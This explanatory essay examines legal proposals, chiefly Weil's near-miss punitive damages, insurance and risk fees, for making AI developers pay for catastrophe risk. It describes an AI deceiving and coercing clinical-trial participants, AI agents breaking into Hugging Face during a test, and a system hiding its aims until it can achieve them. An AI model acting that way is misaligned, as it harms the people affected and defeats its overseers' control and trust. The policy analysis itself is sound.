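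The project could still help people who sue before a disaster, because one of its subjects is what counts as reasonably safe performance by an AI system. A clear answer would make it easier to prove carelessness, which the hospital must prove to recover the cost of its upgrade. It would not help the hospital identify which developer to sue.

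## What legal changes would make AI developers pay for catastrophe risk before a catastrophe?

The woman in Ohio has little chance of recovering money under existing law for an AI disaster that has not happened. Some reformers would still require an injury but greatly increase what a developer owes after a small accident that could have been much worse. Others would charge developers for the risk even if nothing has gone wrong.

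### Punitive damages after a near miss

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a new use for punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. A developer would owe them after a *near miss*, an event that did limited harm but could easily have been a catastrophe.

Ordinary damages do little to deter a developer from risking the largest disasters, because the developer would go bankrupt or nobody would be left to sue. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. He would therefore make the developer pay for the larger risk before such a disaster, while it still has money and courts still exist.

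Somebody must still suffer actual harm before the developer owes anything. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. If the developer had discovered the deception before anyone took the drug, it would have owed nothing, even though it had taken the same risk of catastrophe.

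Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- *S* is the claimant's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- *CP* is the claimant's ordinary damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury also reduce the catastrophe risk.
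- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the injuries the developer could compensate.

Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 million accident to one claimant, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. If this is the only accident it could cause, EP ÷ EA is 1. Then:

- N = $10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $10 million
- CT = $100 million ÷ 1,000 = $100,000
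- S = $10 million × ($100 million ÷ $100,000) = $10 billion

The award is 1,000 times the expected catastrophe loss because the developer has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying it. If 1,000 developers each took this risk, their expected catastrophe losses would total $10 billion, and on average one would have the accident and pay that sum.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but later writes that a court need only estimate the harm the system actually did. In this example, that would make CT $100 million and the award only $10 million. A developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying that award would pay $10,000 on average for a risk worth $10 million. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because $2 billion is the right total only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance was 10%, the total should be $20 billion. The original definition gives the right incentive, but it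 requires the jury to estimate the probability of the accident as well as that of the catastrophe.

Weil also acknowledges that damages for a death usually cover only what the survivors have lost, so the damages for instant and painless human extinction would be zero. He doubts that a court would take the logic that far, but would like legislatures to change the rule.

### Would the Constitution allow a 100-to-1 award?

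The $10 billion award is 100 times the compensation for the accident. The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution limits punitive damages, and in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award that was 145 times the compensation. State Farm had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a driver who had caused a fatal crash, and had assured him that his assets were safe. A jury then found him liable for more than three times his insurance cover. The Utah courts awarded the Campbells $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages against State Farm.

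*State Farm* is the source of the Court's preference for punitive awards below ten times the compensation. Justice Kennedy added that if the compensation is already substantial, the limit may be an equal sum. These limits would remove most of the deterrence that Weil wants:

| Rule | Punitive award after the $100 million accident | Average charge for the $10 million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's formula | $10 billion | $10 million |
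| Nine times compensation | $900 million | $900,000 |
| Equal to compensation | $100 million | $100,000 |

The Court also gave little weight to the kind of economic reasoning on which Weil relies. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in only one case in 50,000. An economist would see that as a reason to multiply the damages, but Kennedy thought it had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

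The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. The widow of a Marlboro smoker had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 97 to 1. Without deciding whether that was too much, the Court held by five votes to four that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A jury can treat a danger to the public as evidence of how badly the defendant behaved, but when a court compares an award with the *potential* harm, it must count only potential harm to the claimant.

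Almost all of N is harm to other people. If the $10 trillion loss fell equally on 340 million Americans, each person would lose about $29,400, and a one-in-a-million chance of that loss is an expected loss of about three cents per person.

Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993), a dispute over oil and gas rights, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and in *Philip Morris* the Court described the case as one about potential harm to the claimant. Weil also told AXRP that a statute announcing the new awards in advance might satisfy much of the Court's concern about fair notice.

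A statute would not answer every objection in *Philip Morris*. Justice Breyer also worried that defendants cannot defend themselves against absent victims, and that juries would have to speculate about how many victims there were. The worry about absent victims is weaker when the catastrophe never happened, because the developer can contest the risk estimate at trial and nobody else will sue over the same loss. But the worry about speculation is stronger, since jurors would be guessing at the probability of something without precedent. A legislature could reduce the guesswork by fixing a formula. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested basing the award on how many items the incident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, with more matches leading to a larger award. Weil finds it arbitrary to weight all the items equally.

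Courts also generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil would drop this requirement, because compensation can be too low to deter a company that was merely careless. He thinks state courts have the power to make this change but probably will not, so he expects it to require legislation.

### Preventing the accident without preventing the catastrophe

Weil's scheme depends on the precautions a developer takes against small accidents also making a catastrophe less likely. The formula expresses this link as an *elasticity*. If precautions that halve the risk of the accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1, and if they reduce the catastrophe risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Training the clinical trial system to be honest in everything it does might reduce both risks, while a filter that blocks misleading emails to patients would reduce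 only the accident risk.

The filter may be much cheaper, so developers might suppress near misses without reducing the catastrophe risk. In theory, the formula removes this incentive. If the filter halves the chance of the $100 million accident to 1 in 2,000, CT also halves and the award doubles to $20 billion. The developer's expected punitive damages stay at $10 million until it reduces N.

This works only if the developer can afford the award. Suppose it has assets of $100 billion and its filters cut the chance of the accident to one in a million. The formula now requires an award of $10 trillion, but the developer can lose only $100 billion. Its expected punitive damages fall from $10 million to $100,000, although a catastrophe is as likely as before. The elasticity terms do not help, because they only compare one injury with another. If every accident a system might cause has an equally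 weak link to catastrophe, EP ÷ EA is still 1.

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect catastrophes to come without warning. He does not think near misses have to be common, since expecting to pay for one could be enough to make companies careful. That is a reasonable hope for clumsy or short-sighted AI systems, but a system that could hide its aims until it was able to achieve them might never cause a near miss.

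### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had to investigate and secure its systems, so the intrusion meets Weil's requirement of actual harm more easily than most AI dangers would.

It is harder to say what larger harm OpenAI risked. Similar agents might have broken into a hospital or a power company, or planted malicious code in software that thousands of businesses download. Human extinction is much further from what happened. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to do well on a test and had no wider goals. Weil would ask whether the company could have been confident of that before the test began.

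To estimate N, he suggests listing the ways in which a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, evaluators would test whether the system is capable of it, and how likely the system would be to do it if it could. The total is a minimum, because the list will be incomplete. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Possible catastrophe | Chance the agents could cause it | Chance they would, if able | Loss | Expected loss |
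|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in widely used software | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $10 million |
| Long failure of a power grid | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $5 million |
| Permanent loss of control over AI | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $10 million |

N would be $25 million. If the court thought OpenAI could pay a $50 billion judgment, N would be $15 million, because ordinary damages would then cover the malicious code.

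The jury would have to estimate these probabilities using only what OpenAI knew or should have known before the test. Under Weil's approach, evaluators can use the intrusion to identify which dangers to study, but they should not raise their estimates because of it. Jurors would find that hard after weeks of evidence about a break-in. They should also count only the risk from this test, not the risk from releasing the same model later.

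Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million. If the chance of such an intrusion had been 10%, the punitive award would be $250 million, and if it had been 1%, the award would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI would therefore save money by arguing that the intrusion had been likely, but this would help Hugging Face prove that OpenAI was careless. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the loss, the award could not exceed $45 million in either case.

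### Charges that do not wait for an accident

A charge that applies before any accident would avoid the problem of missing near misses. There are four main options:

| Charge | Who sets the amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based damages | A judge or jury | Courts would have to stop requiring harm |
| Statutory claim | A legislature, or a court following its formula | Uninjured private claimants lack standing in federal court |
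| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | Insurers cannot cover the largest losses |
| Risk fee or tax | A government agency | The agency must estimate the risk in advance |

To award risk-based damages, courts would have to adopt something like Adar and Perry's view that carelessness is a wrong even if it hurts nobody. A statute could do this more directly, as Vermont's did for medical monitoring. It could also let the state attorney general bring the claim, which would avoid sending $13 payments to millions of people.

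Weil wants compulsory insurance as well as punitive damages. Developers would need more cover as their systems became more dangerous. They could not release a system unless an insurer covered it or investors put up enough money instead. A developer that dismissed the danger would have to persuade a more cautious company that it was right.

However, an insurer needs to be able to estimate a loss and know that it has a limit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes both among its tests of whether a risk is insurable, and an AI catastrophe would probably fail them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover against the one-in-a-million catastrophe is only $20,000, because the insurer would not pay the rest of the $10 trillion loss.

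Insurance and punitive damages would work better together. If the policy also covered the $10 billion award after a near miss, a fair premium would include another $10 million for that 1-in-1,000 chance, and every developer would pay for the catastrophe risk in advance. The statute would have to permit such policies, since some states prohibit insurance against punitive damages. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can make insurance so expensive that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

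In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which only the developer would be strictly liable, up to a fixed sum. Trout argues that a cap changes little because no company can pay more than it has, but this is true only if the cap is near the developer's total assets. For example, a $20 billion cap would protect most of the wealth of a $100 billion company. Weil rejects the nuclear model because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses.

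*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government fee for uninsurable losses. Developers would pay it each time they trained a model above a certain size. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the government would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. If respondents expected 10% of the group to put a risk above 1 in 1,000 but 25% did, those 25% would earn a bonus. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

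Trout thinks the fee would give developers a clearer signal than Weil's awards, which might lead them to spend on lawyers instead of safety. But the survey only measures what experts believe, and they may all be wrong about this. He also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used for training, though he criticizes nuclear fees for depending on a plant's maximum output, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. His own fee would have the same flaw unless safer developers paid less.

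Weil makes a related objection to taxing AI risk. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size can pose very different dangers. A jury examining a system that has already failed knows more than an agency setting a tax beforehand. This is a good argument against a flat tax, but it is less persuasive for a system that never produces a near miss, because no jury will ever examine it. A fee is also easier to collect, since in the earlier example each of the 1,000 developers would pay $10 million instead of one owing $10 billion.

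### Has any legislature adopted such a charge?

No law reported up to December 2026 appears to charge AI developers according to the catastrophe risk they create. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came fairly close. It would have let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that broke the bill's safety rules and created an imminent risk to public safety, even if nobody had been hurt. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, regardless of how large the risk was. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. This should make near misses harder to hide, but the law does not charge developers for the risk behind them.

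In February 2026, Weil was still presenting strict liability, insurance that scales with capabilities, and punitive damages as proposals, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). He told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid to oppose the technology companies. He thought his ideas would have a better chance if politicians were seriously considering a ban or a pause, because making developers pay for the risks they create is a milder step.
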